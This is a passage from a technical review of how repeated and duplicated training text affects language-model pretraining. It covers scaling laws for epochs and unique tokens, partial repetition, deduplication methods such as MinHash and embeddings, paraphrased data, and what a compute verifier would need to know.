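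Qin and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, it gives an R* of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters, close to the 2023 value of 15, and about 4 for one with 600 million. For the ten-pass model, R* would be 0.7. Its 1 trillion unique tokens would then be equivalent to at most 1.7 trillion, however often they were repeated, whereas the 2023 formula gives 7.8 trillion after ten epochs. By extrapolating, Qin and colleagues conclude that four epochs is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that larger models should use fewer.

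When the formula is multiplied out, the two exponents nearly cancel, leaving N with an exponent of only 0.01, so R* is close to K · U^−0.42. By this formula, the value of repetition depends almost entirely on the amount of unique text, and the more unique text there is, the less its repeats are worth in proportion. The 95 percent interval for the first exponent runs from −0.71 to −0.15, so such a close cancellation may be a coincidence.

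One of Chai and Xiong's two explanations for the conflict is that the studies estimated η differently. Qin and colleagues solved a fitted loss law for the η that reproduces a run's observed loss, whereas Chai and Xiong read η off measured single-epoch curves. Where the curve is flat, a small error in the fitted law becomes a large error in η. This is a serious concern because the single-epoch part of Qin and colleagues' law is typically off by about 4 percent of the loss, while the whole difference between four epochs and one in the 2023 study was 0.5 percent. Qin and colleagues themselves note that η absorbs any error in the single-epoch fit.

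The other explanation is that the studies used different training settings. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, up to a value of 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used none. Without weight decay, models with little text per parameter overfit badly, which may be why repeats were worth so little at the low end of Chai and Xiong's grid.

The first explanation is better supported but doesn't fully account for the disagreement. When Chai and Xiong applied the fitted-law method to their own runs, η showed no consistent trend with tokens per parameter. So the method can hide a rising trend, but it didn't turn that trend into a falling one on their data. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to measure single-epoch curves for models with tuned weight decay.

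*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. Xu, Wu and colleagues trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay. The difference in loss between the smaller and larger datasets widened as the models grew. If R* depended almost only on U, as in Qin and colleagues' formula, that difference would be nearly the same at every model size. Both groups tuned weight decay, so it can't explain this disagreement.

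*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) compared the competing formulas on new FineWeb training runs, most of them 2 to 64 epochs long. Lovelace and colleagues' four-constant penalty generally fit best, ahead of Qin and colleagues' formula. An added penalty also fit Chai and Xiong's grid better than the effective-token form did, with a typical error of 3 percent compared with 13 percent.

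### Larger datasets in theory

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs and is simple enough to allow proofs. They asked how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match R passes over the original. This ratio, the effective reuse rate, is U_eq/U in the notation above.

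In their main theorem, the excess error after R epochs on U examples is proportional to log(RU)/(RU) as long as R is much smaller than log U. The error depends only on the product RU, so a repeated example reduces it as much as a new one. When R is much larger than log U, the error is proportional to 1/U, a limit set by the noise in the U examples, and more epochs no longer help. The error after a single pass is above this limit by a factor that grows with log U, and repetition can remove only this factor. The reuse rate therefore levels off at a value proportional to log U. For a second kind of data, in which a few features are common and most are rare, as with words in a language, it levels off at a power of U.

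The logarithm depends on training with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). If the learning rate declines during training, as it usually does for language models, a single pass can come within a constant factor of the limit. Yan and colleagues show that the reuse rate then can't exceed a certain bound, however large the dataset is, but they don't establish how it approaches that bound.

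They also trained a language model with 300 million parameters for 100 epochs on each of five datasets, from 200 million to 2 billion unique tokens, again with a constant learning rate. For each dataset, they found the epoch at which the text processed so far was worth only 75 percent as much as the same amount of fresh text. That epoch was about 0.80 · log U + 5.21, where U is the number of unique tokens in billions. This gives 5.2 epochs for 1 billion tokens and a difference of less than two epochs between the smallest and largest datasets. Chai and Xiong's half-value formula also implies that the number of epochs rises with dataset size, but more steeply, to about double for ten times the text.

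The result contradicts that of Qin and colleagues, whose R* falls as the dataset grows. Qin and colleagues cite the theory as showing that reuse improves with model size, but N in Yan and colleagues' paper is the dataset size.

The table shows what each formula or experiment implies when one of the quantities changes.

| Source | Larger model, same unique text | Larger model, unique text in proportion | Same model, more unique text |
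|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | repetition hurts more | not tested | hurts less |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simplest penalty | hurts more | no change | hurts less |
| Chai and Xiong, excess loss | hurts more | little change | hurts less |
| Qin and colleagues, R* | almost no change | repeats worth less | repeats worth less |
| Yan and colleagues, language models | not tested | not tested | repeats worth more |

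Only Qin and colleagues' study is in the last column, and its method is the most sensitive to small errors. For now, it seems more probable that more unique text makes a model of a given size more tolerant of repetition. None of these experiments trained a model above a few billion parameters on repeated data, so the evidence is weakest for the models that developers would have to declare.

### The same counts with a different recipe

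Even studies that agree that larger models reach their lowest loss after fewer epochs differ widely on how many. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, also used 1 billion unique tokens of web text. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached its lowest loss after 8 epochs with a conventional batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments), 20 with a smaller batch, and 32 with further changes to the recipe. For a model with 153 million parameters, the numbers were 40, 112 and 240. Chai and Xiong, with the same amount of text and models of similar size, had found about 4 for the larger model and 15 for the smaller, so the two studies' results differ by a factor of up to 16.

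The size of the penalty varies just as much. At about four bytes per token, typical for English, Chai and Xiong's 0.0203 bits per byte corresponds to roughly 0.06 in the units of P. That is more than double the 0.023 that Lovelace and colleagues found on FineWeb and about 20 times the 0.0029 they found for the 2023 runs. Part of the difference is probably because Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay or dropout, while the 2023 study used both. The text, model sizes and optimisers also differed.

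For the same reason, a limit on useful compute found in one of these studies doesn't apply to every developer. Baron and colleagues found that with 100 million unique tokens and Lovelace and colleagues' recipe, the best achievable predicted loss stops improving somewhere between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and then gets worse. That recipe keeps the learning rate and weight decay the same at every scale. When Baron and colleagues adjusted both to the size of the run and averaged the predictions of several models, the loss kept falling up to 10²⁰ FLOP.

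### Common ground and the figures a verifier needs

At the sizes they tested, all these studies find that a second epoch over a whole dataset is worth nearly as much as fresh text, that later epochs are worth less, and that a fixed amount of text can improve a model only so far under a given training recipe. At equal compute, repeated text is at best about as good as fresh text. None of the studies supports a single safe number of epochs for all models.

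The 2026 laws also all require the same inputs, namely the number of parameters (N), the unique tokens (U) and the epochs (R). None can be applied with compute alone. For an ordinary model trained on a whole dataset R times, compute (C) is approximately 6NUR, so a verifier who has the declared compute needs only two of the three inputs to calculate the third. For a mixture-of-experts model, the verifier would also need the total parameters.

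A verifier can use these figures to calculate z and tell a mild case from a severe one. At z = 0.6, the four-epoch case, the estimated increase in loss ranges from about 0.002 with the smallest constant to about 0.03 with the largest. At z = 4.5, the ten-pass case, it ranges from 0.013 to nearly 0.3. To narrow these ranges, the verifier would need to know how the developer trained the model, or have results from smaller models trained with the same recipe.

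## Does it matter which tokens are repeated?

The laws for repeated data assume that a developer repeats the whole dataset equally often. In practice a training set combines many sources, and developers go through some of them more often than others, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. Repeating some of the data while the rest appears once is partial repetition. Suppose a fraction f of the tokens processed comes from a subset that appears R_sub times. Chai and Xiong then count the unique tokens as:

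U = D · (1 − f + f/R_sub)

The term 1 − f is the text that appears once, and f/R_sub is the subset counted once. A verifier who knows only D and U can calculate the average number of epochs, D/U, but not f or R_sub.

### Damage from a tenth of the tokens

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a family of models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main runs, 90 percent of the tokens appeared once and 10 percent came from a small, repeated subset. They kept that 10 percent share fixed and varied the size of the subset, so a model might see 1 percent of the total 10 times or 0.01 percent 1,000 times.

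Repeating a large subset a few times or a tiny subset very many times did little damage, but the damage in between was surprisingly large. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was repeating about 100 million tokens 100 times. This raised its loss to roughly that of an ordinary model with 340 to 400 million parameters, although nine tenths of the larger model's training text was new.

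The damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated subset approached zero, which means the model had nearly memorised it. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a medium-sized subset is small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity. They also found that repetition harmed some abilities much more than the average loss suggested. One test repeated the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* eleven times in a row, which a model can predict well by copying from earlier in the text. When 3 percent of the training tokens were repeats, at the most damaging number of repetitions, several models did no better on this test than models a third of their size. On overall loss, the same models performed like models at most 1.15 times smaller.

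### Six models and up to 20,000 repeats

In those experiments every model processed the same number of tokens, so the one with 800 million parameters had 125 tokens per parameter and smaller models had more. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead scaled the training data with model size in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They trained six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. They trained most sizes at several lengths, between 5 and 80 tokens per parameter, but the largest only at 20 tokens per parameter.

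The repeated share was again 10 percent. Each document in the subset appeared up to 20,000 times, and the researchers scattered the copies at random among the other documents. They measured loss on about 150 million tokens from documents they kept out of training.

Loss was highest at an intermediate replay count for every model size. Across the 25 combinations of model size and training length, the worst run had a loss 1.0 to 4.2 percent above the run without repeats (median 3.1 percent). The peaks were often broad, and sometimes loss fell only slightly from the peak at the highest replay counts. The replay count with the highest loss fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest, and training length hardly affected it.

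Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression, so it need not come from anything peculiar to language models. Their regression model has access to only some of the inputs that determine the answer, and each training example therefore contains an error due to the missing inputs. Errors in different examples tend to cancel out, but all copies of one example contain the same error. With n unique examples and r copies each of d others, the formula for the added test error reduces, for a model with one parameter, to roughly:

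(n + r²d)/(n + rd)²

The r² appears because identical errors add up instead of cancelling. For example, suppose a training set has 900 unique examples and 100 further places. The added error is 0.0010 times the variance due to the missing inputs if 100 different examples fill those places, and 0.0019 times that variance if ten examples fill them with ten copies each. In a model with many parameters, the error stops growing in this way once the repeated subset has fewer examples than the model has parameters, because the model can then fit every repeated example exactly, and a smaller subset distorts less of the model.

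### Compute-equivalent gain

A loss increase of 3 percent is hard to interpret, so Chudnovsky and colleagues converted it to compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute that a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute actually used. A value of 1 means the repeats did not increase the loss, and 0.67 means a run without them could have reached the same loss with 67 percent of the compute. The compute loss is 1 minus the gain.

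To calculate it, the researchers fitted a curve to six runs without repeats, one for each model size, all at 20 tokens per parameter:

L = 2.365 + 664,700/C^0.317

Solving this for C gives the compute that matches any measured loss:

C* = (664,700/(L − 2.365))^(1/0.317)

The gain is C*/C. At 20 tokens per parameter, the training compute C is 120N² for a model with N parameters, so the largest model used 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The curve predicts a loss of 2.93 at that compute without repeats. In the worst case the model's gain was 0.67, which corresponds to a loss of about 3.00, or 2.6 percent higher.

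This small increase is equivalent to losing a third of the compute for two reasons. Only 0.56 of the 2.93 is above the floor of 2.365, and the repeats raised that part by about 14 percent. The part above the floor also shrinks slowly as compute grows, so undoing a 14 percent increase takes about 1.5 times the compute (1.14^(1/0.317)).

The worst compute losses, from the smallest model to the largest, were 19, 19, 21, 21, 26 and 33 percent. The table compares the smallest and largest models, with losses calculated from the fitted curve.

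| | 34 million parameters | 344 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 680 million | 6.9 billion |
| Worst replay count | about 1,400 | about 155 |
| Unique tokens in the subset | about 50,000 | about 4.5 million |
| Loss without repeats | 4.81 | 2.93 |
| Part of that loss above the floor | 2.45 | 0.56 |
| Loss increase in the worst case | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Compute loss | 19% | 33% |

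The larger model's loss increased less, but its compute loss was greater because its loss was closer to the floor. The rise from 19 to 33 percent therefore doesn't show that repetition harms larger models' predictions more.

The curve has three constants but is fitted to only six points, each from a single run. Chudnovsky and colleagues report that the 33 percent figure holds up when they leave out any one point, but they treat all the compute figures as point estimates and only the peak itself as robust. The curve misses the measured losses by up to about 0.015, and an error of that size for the largest model would put its compute loss anywhere from 28 to 38 percent. The paper describes the smaller models as closer to the floor and therefore more uncertain, but its curve implies the reverse, which makes the 33 percent the most sensitive of the six figures.

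The trend in the worst replay count is no safer to extrapolate. The count is roughly proportional to N^−0.96, so it would fall below one repeat at about 60 billion parameters, which is meaningless. The exponent also depends on whether N includes embeddings, which make up 29 million of the smallest model's 34 million parameters but only half of the largest model's. Without them, the exponent would be about −0.6.

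### An average of 1.1 epochs

In the worst run at 344 million parameters, D was 6.9 billion and U was 6.2 billion, an average of 1.11 epochs. With a repeated share of 10 percent, the average would be 1.10 if the repeated subset appeared 10 times and 1.11 if it appeared 20,000 times, so the average is almost the same for the harmless runs as for the worst one.

Putting 1.11 epochs into Chai and Xiong's formula for whole datasets gives an excess loss of less than 0.0001 bits per byte. The actual excess was about 0.03 at four bytes per token, some 300 times more. The formula also fails when the verifier knows which part the developer repeated. One of Chai and Xiong's models, with 45 million parameters, took half of its tokens from a subset that appeared eight times:

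| Method | Excess loss, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Whole-dataset formula with the average number of epochs | 0.002 |
| Whole-dataset formula for the subset, multiplied by its share | 0.11 |
| Measured on web text | 0.032 |

They fitted a separate law for partial repetition, in which the excess loss is proportional to f^1.63 · z_sub^0.53, where z_sub is z calculated for the subset alone. The fit covers subsets that appear up to 32 times. It can't be right at much higher counts, because its predicted loss keeps rising where Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the loss falls again.

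### Order, concentration and source

Two runs with the same N, D and U can also end with different losses. Chai and Xiong trained models with 59 to 511 million parameters on 1 billion unique tokens and changed only the order of the repeats. Reshuffling the blocks of data within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Repeating each block several times in a row raised it by up to 0.46 bits per byte. For comparison, a single epoch gives a loss of about 1.1. Few developers would choose to repeat blocks in a row, so the 0.46 increase is better read as an upper extreme than as a typical error.

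Consecutive repeats also nearly removed the difference between the loss on training text and the loss on new text. In one case the difference fell from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte while the loss on new text rose. A verifier who took a small difference as a sign of little repetition would be misled.

Concentrating the repeats on less text also does harm, though much less. Chai and Xiong compared taking half of the training tokens from a subset that appears twice with taking a third from a subset that appears four times. In both cases U is 0.75D and the average is 1.33 epochs. The loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher in the more concentrated version, averaged over web text, code and books, and it was higher in all 18 paired comparisons. In similar runs, the less concentrated version raised the loss by about the same amount compared with using only fresh text.

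The source has a larger effect. After 16 epochs of code, a model with 59 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens had a loss 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest, while on books its loss hadn't risen. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, training for 12 epochs instead of one raised the loss by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte on code, but not on web text. In general, the loss rose more steeply for sources with lower entropy, whose tokens are more predictable from frequency alone.

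Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. They mixed one specialised source at a time with unrepeated web text and trained on more than 100 tokens per parameter. Loss on the specialised text was lowest after 5 to 6 passes for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. Domains with lower loss did best with more passes (a correlation of −0.94), but the data points come from only four domains.

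In Li and colleagues' main experiment, each extra pass replaced web text with specialised text, so the best number of passes partly reflects the benefit of training on more text from that domain. When they instead kept the specialised share fixed and replaced fresh tokens with repeats, performance on mathematics fell little up to four passes, while performance on code, Wikipedia and medical text got clearly worse. The source of the repeated tokens therefore matters, but the evidence that repetition harms performance on code more than on prose comes mainly from small models trained on one source at a time.

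### Scarce text in a large mixture

Other experiments seem to show that heavy repetition is harmless or even desirable. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters on a scarce source mixed with plentiful other text. In their main example, they limited the German text to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and never repeated the English. The number of passes that gave the lowest loss on German rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, compared with the usual advice of about four epochs for a single source. They attribute the difference to the fresh English tokens, which act as regularization.

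Different baselines partly explain that contrast. The four-epoch figure comes from comparing repeated text with fresh text at equal compute, whereas Sedova and colleagues studied how many times to use German text when no more is available. When the 2023 experiments tested the same question with a single source, the best number of passes could also be far above four.

There is better evidence that mixing itself helps. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), based on about 1,000 runs with models of 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters, reports that adding English data to repeated Arabic data improved both the loss and the task scores more than adjusting settings such as weight decay did. It also reports that this advantage grew with model size.

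These results are consistent with those of Chudnovsky and colleagues. Twenty passes is far below the 155 that did the most damage to their largest model, and that team measured loss on general text instead of on the scarce domain. Loss on general text may hardly change when data is repeated only a few times. When Li and colleagues replaced fresh mathematics with mathematics repeated two or four times, the loss on news and scientific papers stayed almost the same. A verifier concerned with one dangerous specialty could therefore miss an important difference by checking only loss on general text.

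The average number of epochs doesn't separate the two situations either. For a model with 539 million parameters and 50 million German tokens, Sedova and colleagues found that the best share of German was 1.9 percent. Over a full run of about 54 billion tokens, the model would pass over the German text about 20 times, yet the average across all the data would be 1.02 epochs, close to the 1.11 of the run that wasted a third of its compute.

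The best number of passes also depends on the model and the length of the run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed 117 million tokens from high-quality Wikipedia articles with web text, for a total of 3.7 billion tokens. Loss on the Wikipedia text was lowest at about 24 passes for a model with 30 million parameters, but at only about 5 for models with 757 million and 1.17 billion. The larger models were trained on 3 to 5 tokens per parameter, compared with about 100 in Sedova and colleagues' full runs. This may explain much of the difference between 5 passes and 20.

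Small test runs can be badly misleading for this reason. For the model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture for the full run was 85 percent web text, but a test one sixteenth as long gave Wikipedia alone as the best choice, because a run that short repeats Wikipedia only about twice. When Zhou and colleagues also cut the Wikipedia text to a sixteenth, so that the test had the same number of passes as the full run, the estimate came within 10 percentage points of the best mixture. A verifier who wants to measure the effect of repetition with smaller runs would likewise need to know the number of passes over each source.

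## What counts as a unique token?

Developers can count the passes over each source only if they can tell repeated text from new text. A web page can reappear word for word, with a different date, in another language, or as a paraphrase written by a language model. The deduplication level (exact copy, near copy or same meaning) determines which of these versions the developer counts as unique.

### Exact copies

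A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and identical texts always get the same number. To remove exact copies, a developer stores the number of every document and drops any later document whose number is already on the list. This takes little time or compute, but two documents that differ by one comma get different numbers, so both stay.

Developers can also hash smaller pieces of text, as C4's creators did with paragraphs. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) looked for copied passages wherever they start. They joined the whole dataset into one string and sorted all positions in it alphabetically by the text that follows. Positions where the same passage begins end up next to each other, so a single scan finds every repeat. They removed repeated passages of at least 50 tokens.

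### Near copies

The standard method for finding near copies is MinHash. It represents each document as the set of its runs of, for example, five consecutive words (5-grams). The similarity of two documents, called the Jaccard similarity, is the number of different runs they share divided by the number of different runs found in either.

The sentences "The minister opened the new bridge on Monday" and "The minister opened the new bridge on Tuesday" each have four runs of five words, and three of these are the same in both. Together they have five different runs, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

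Comparing every pair of documents this way would take far too long for a web-sized collection, so MinHash reduces each set to a few numbers. A hash function gives each of the five runs an effectively random number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number for each sentence. Suppose the three shared runs get 41, 17 and 88, the run ending in "Monday" gets 63, and the run ending in "Tuesday" gets 25. The smallest number is 17 for both sentences, so they match. With another hash function, the shared runs might get 52, 70 and 34, the "Monday" run 90, and the "Tuesday" run 9. The smallest numbers are then 34 and 9, so the sentences don't match. The sentences match whenever the smallest of the five numbers belongs to a shared run, and the probability of that is 3/5, the same as their similarity.

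With many hash functions, the developer can set roughly how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used 112 functions in 14 groups of eight, and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agreed in at least one group. Two documents with similarity s meet this condition with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. Lee and colleagues used 450 groups of 20, then compared the matching documents in more detail. The table shows how often each setting matches a pair.

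| Similarity | 14 groups of 8 | 450 groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.85 | 99% | nearly 100% |

The two sentences about the bridge would usually both count as unique. But in a 500-word article, changing one word in the middle affects only five of the 496 runs, so the similarity is 0.98 and either setting would almost certainly find the copy. Other projects use different settings. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), for example, describes a dataset deduplicated with 13-grams and a threshold of 0.8.

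### Early evidence for removing duplicates

Lee and colleagues applied both their methods to four widely used datasets. C4 and RealNews had already been deduplicated, but many duplicates remained. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4.

| Dataset | Near copies, share of documents | Copied passages, share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.6% | 19.4% |
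| One Billion Word (single sentences) | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| English Wikipedia | 0.4% | 2.8% |

Neither method is stricter on every dataset. Searching for copied passages finds little in the collection of single sentences because 90 percent of them are shorter than the 50-token minimum. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that, in another dataset, a fuzzy hashing method marked only about 0.7 percent of documents as near copies, while a search for copied passages in the longer documents found that 21.7 percent of their bytes were duplicates.

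Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original and the deduplicated versions of C4. After one epoch, 1.9 percent of the tokens that the model trained on the original generated without a prompt belonged to passages copied from its training data. Deduplication cut this to between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. The models trained on deduplicated text generally predicted other text no worse, although they had trained on less data.

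Duplicates also distort held-out loss. About 4.6 percent of the documents in C4's held-out set had a near copy in the training set. In the One Billion Word dataset, an existing model had a perplexity of 10.1 on held-out sentences with a near copy in the training set and 23.6 on the rest. A developer who removes only exact copies from the held-out text can therefore report a loss that is too low.

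### Within one crawl or across all of them

The FineWeb experiments give a reason to be careful when removing duplicates, though Lee and colleagues saw no disadvantage in it and thought that thoroughness mattered more than the choice of method. FineWeb comes from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of parts of the web, collected since 2007. After basic filtering, Penedo and colleagues had about 36 trillion tokens. They first ran MinHash across all snapshots, starting with the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens and removed up to 90 percent of the data in the oldest snapshots.

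They tested each version by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on a random sample of 350 billion tokens. Deduplicating across all snapshots barely improved the benchmark scores over no deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately kept 20 trillion tokens and raised the scores to the level of RefinedWeb, a strong earlier dataset.

To find out why, they looked at one snapshot from 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that the global pass had kept and another on the text it had removed, after deduplicating that text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the global pass had deleted them from the older snapshots and left the worse pages.

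Less drastic global methods, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each repeated line, also lowered the scores. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

More removal is therefore not always better, but this isn't evidence that copies are good in themselves, because removing them also changed the mix of good and bad text. In *Primus* (2025), a project on cybersecurity text, the developers selected relevant pages from FineWeb and then deduplicated them. Deduplication reduced the set from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. A model trained on the deduplicated set did significantly better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on a random 0.23 billion tokens from the set with duplicates. Deduplication probably couldn't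 leave mostly junk behind, because the developers had already filtered the text.

*FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual version, combines the two approaches. Its developers deduplicated each language globally but recorded how many copies each document had, then used those counts to decide which documents to repeat, a step they call rehydration. Rehydration improved the results even in languages where deduplication alone had done little. A dataset built this way repeats some documents on purpose, so even a single pass through it includes repeated documents.

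### One dataset, several values of U

The FineWeb experiments also show how much the number of unique tokens, U, depends on the rule for counting them.

| What counts as a copy | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Nothing (after basic filtering) | 36 trillion |
| Near copies within the same snapshot | 20 trillion |
| The same, plus pages with the same web address | 5.6 trillion |
| The same, plus repeated lines instead of web addresses | 4.4 trillion |
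| Near copies across all snapshots | 4 trillion |

A developer who trained for one pass over the 20 trillion tokens could truthfully declare either one epoch under the rule for single snapshots or an average of about five under the global rule. A model with 500 billion parameters would have 40 unique tokens per parameter under the first rule and 8 under the second.

Duplication in a large dataset barely shows up in small experiments. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which 100 snapshots of 200 billion tokens are all identical. A random sample of 1 billion tokens is then more than 99 percent distinct text, even though every document appears 100 times in the full set. A sample of 1 trillion tokens contains only about 199 billion distinct tokens, each of which appears five times on average.

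For this reason, the laws for repeated data could be applied to differently deduplicated datasets as if all their tokens were unique. Lovelace and colleagues used at most 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, too few for copies in different snapshots to matter much. A verifier who applies such a law to a run of 20 trillion tokens must choose which value of U to use. The global value is closer to the law's U, which counts each text once. But the law compares repeated text with fresh text of the same quality, and the globally deduplicated version of FineWeb contained worse text. The law would therefore predict better results for the globally deduplicated version, even though it produced weaker models.

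### Same meaning

A text and its translation share almost no words, so neither hashing nor MinHash would identify one as a copy of the other. To find texts with the same meaning, a developer can use an embedding model, which turns each document into a vector (a list of numbers). Vectors of texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when their directions are identical, and the developer treats two documents as copies if this cosine is above a chosen threshold.

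Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested whether such texts also act as copies during training. They took 1,000 documents from a deduplicated collection of educational web pages and altered them in several ways, including translating them into Chinese, French and German. They then compared each document's gradient, which determines how training on it would adjust the model's parameters, with the gradients of its altered versions.

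In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts. Similarity depended instead on the language and other surface features, such as capital letters. In more capable models, a text and its translation consistently had more similar gradients than unrelated texts did. This similarity also grew during training, and sooner in larger models. A Chinese translation of an English article may therefore be mostly new to a small model but largely a repeat for a large one.

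### Near neighbours in 190 million documents

Large models also train on larger datasets, which are more likely to contain two documents with nearly the same meaning. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from the same collection, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour.

If documents were spread evenly in all directions, the average distance to the nearest neighbour would shrink as a power of the number of documents. The measurements fit this pattern up to about 1 million documents. Beyond 10 million, the distance shrank much faster, so counting near neighbours in a small sample would underestimate the number in the full dataset. In a collection of 44 million documents written by language models, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of the size.

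The embedding model could partly explain the departure. It had only 300 million parameters, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't use all directions in the embedding space evenly. If it cannot distinguish two specialised articles on the same subject, they will appear to have the same meaning when they don't.

### Effective documents

The study combines the two effects in one formula. If a training run draws n documents at random from K equally common meanings, the effective number of documents is:

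n_eff = n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

ρ is the average similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, after subtracting what all documents have in common. If ρ is 0, such documents are as different as unrelated ones, and n_eff equals n. The average number of other documents that share a document's meaning is (n − 1)/K.

With 1 billion documents and 500 million meanings, (n − 1)/K is about 2. If ρ is 0.1, n_eff is 1 billion divided by 1.2, or about 833 million documents. If ρ is 0.5, n_eff is 1 billion divided by 2, or 500 million. The same dataset is effectively smaller for the more capable model, which has the higher ρ. As n grows, n_eff approaches K/ρ, which is 5 billion documents in the first case and 1 billion in the second.

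If ρ is 1, the formula gives 333 million, which is fewer than the number of meanings because the random draws repeat some meanings many times and others not at all. If every meaning had exactly two documents, n_eff would be n/(1 + ρ), or 500 million for ρ = 1.

The number n_eff describes how much random noise remains in the average gradient of many documents, whereas effective tokens describe the held-out loss, so the two aren't directly comparable. Kazdan and colleagues connect them by assuming that the loss above its floor falls as a power of n_eff.

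### What small pilot runs miss

Kazdan and colleagues measured the effect on loss by training models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. The smaller models followed the usual scaling law even when the pool was small. The larger ones had rapidly growing loss penalties compared with models that had practically unlimited unique text. A developer who extrapolated from only the smaller models would have expected the larger ones to do better than they did.

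These pools contained exact copies as a stand-in for translations and paraphrases, because the team couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognise shared meaning. They describe this as a worst case. They trained each model on the compute-optimal amount of data, so the largest processed about ten times as many tokens as the smallest and repeated each document about ten times as often, which alone would make its penalty larger.

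Kazdan and colleagues found that the ratio of compute to pool size didn't fully explain the penalty, which they take as a sign that larger models are more sensitive to meaning. Their theory makes this interpretation doubtful, because two exact copies have the same gradient in a model of any size. The results support the warning about pilot runs, but not yet the claim that texts with the same meaning harm large models as much as exact copies.

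The number of meanings, K, is also hard to measure. The study estimates it by embedding a sample of the training text and counting the documents that share a meaning with another document in the sample. If 1 percent of a sample of 1 million documents did, K would be about 100 million. For exact copies, this worked almost as well as knowing the true pool size, with an average error in the predicted loss of 0.9 percent instead of 0.8. For translations and paraphrases, someone would first have to decide how similar two documents' vectors must be for the documents to count as having the same meaning.

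### Are paraphrases new data?

Developers short of text can have a language model rewrite documents they already have. Most of the rewritten text would probably count as unique at the exact-copy and near-copy levels, but its value for training varies widely.

Qin and colleagues' law for repeated tokens puts a limit, R*, on the value of repeats. They fitted the same kind of law to paraphrases. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote up to 16 versions of each document as questions, mathematics, encyclopedia text, FAQs or tables. The table gives the fitted limits at 20 unique tokens per parameter, as multiples of the original text.

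| Parameters | Limit for repeats | Limit for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 94 million | 8 | 8 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |

Paraphrases were clearly better than plain repeats for models below about 50 million parameters, and clearly worse for models above about 190 million. Qin and colleagues conclude by extrapolation that paraphrasing is ineffective from 7 billion parameters upwards. Errors in the fitted single-epoch law affect these limits as much as they affect the limits for repeats. The model that wrote the paraphrases was small, and a stronger one might have produced more useful text.

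The study's training compute excludes the compute used to generate the paraphrases. By the estimates behind 6ND, generating a token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes at least 3.4 billion operations. Training the 600-million-parameter model on that token takes 3.6 billion, so using a paraphrased dataset can nearly double the total compute without changing the training figure.

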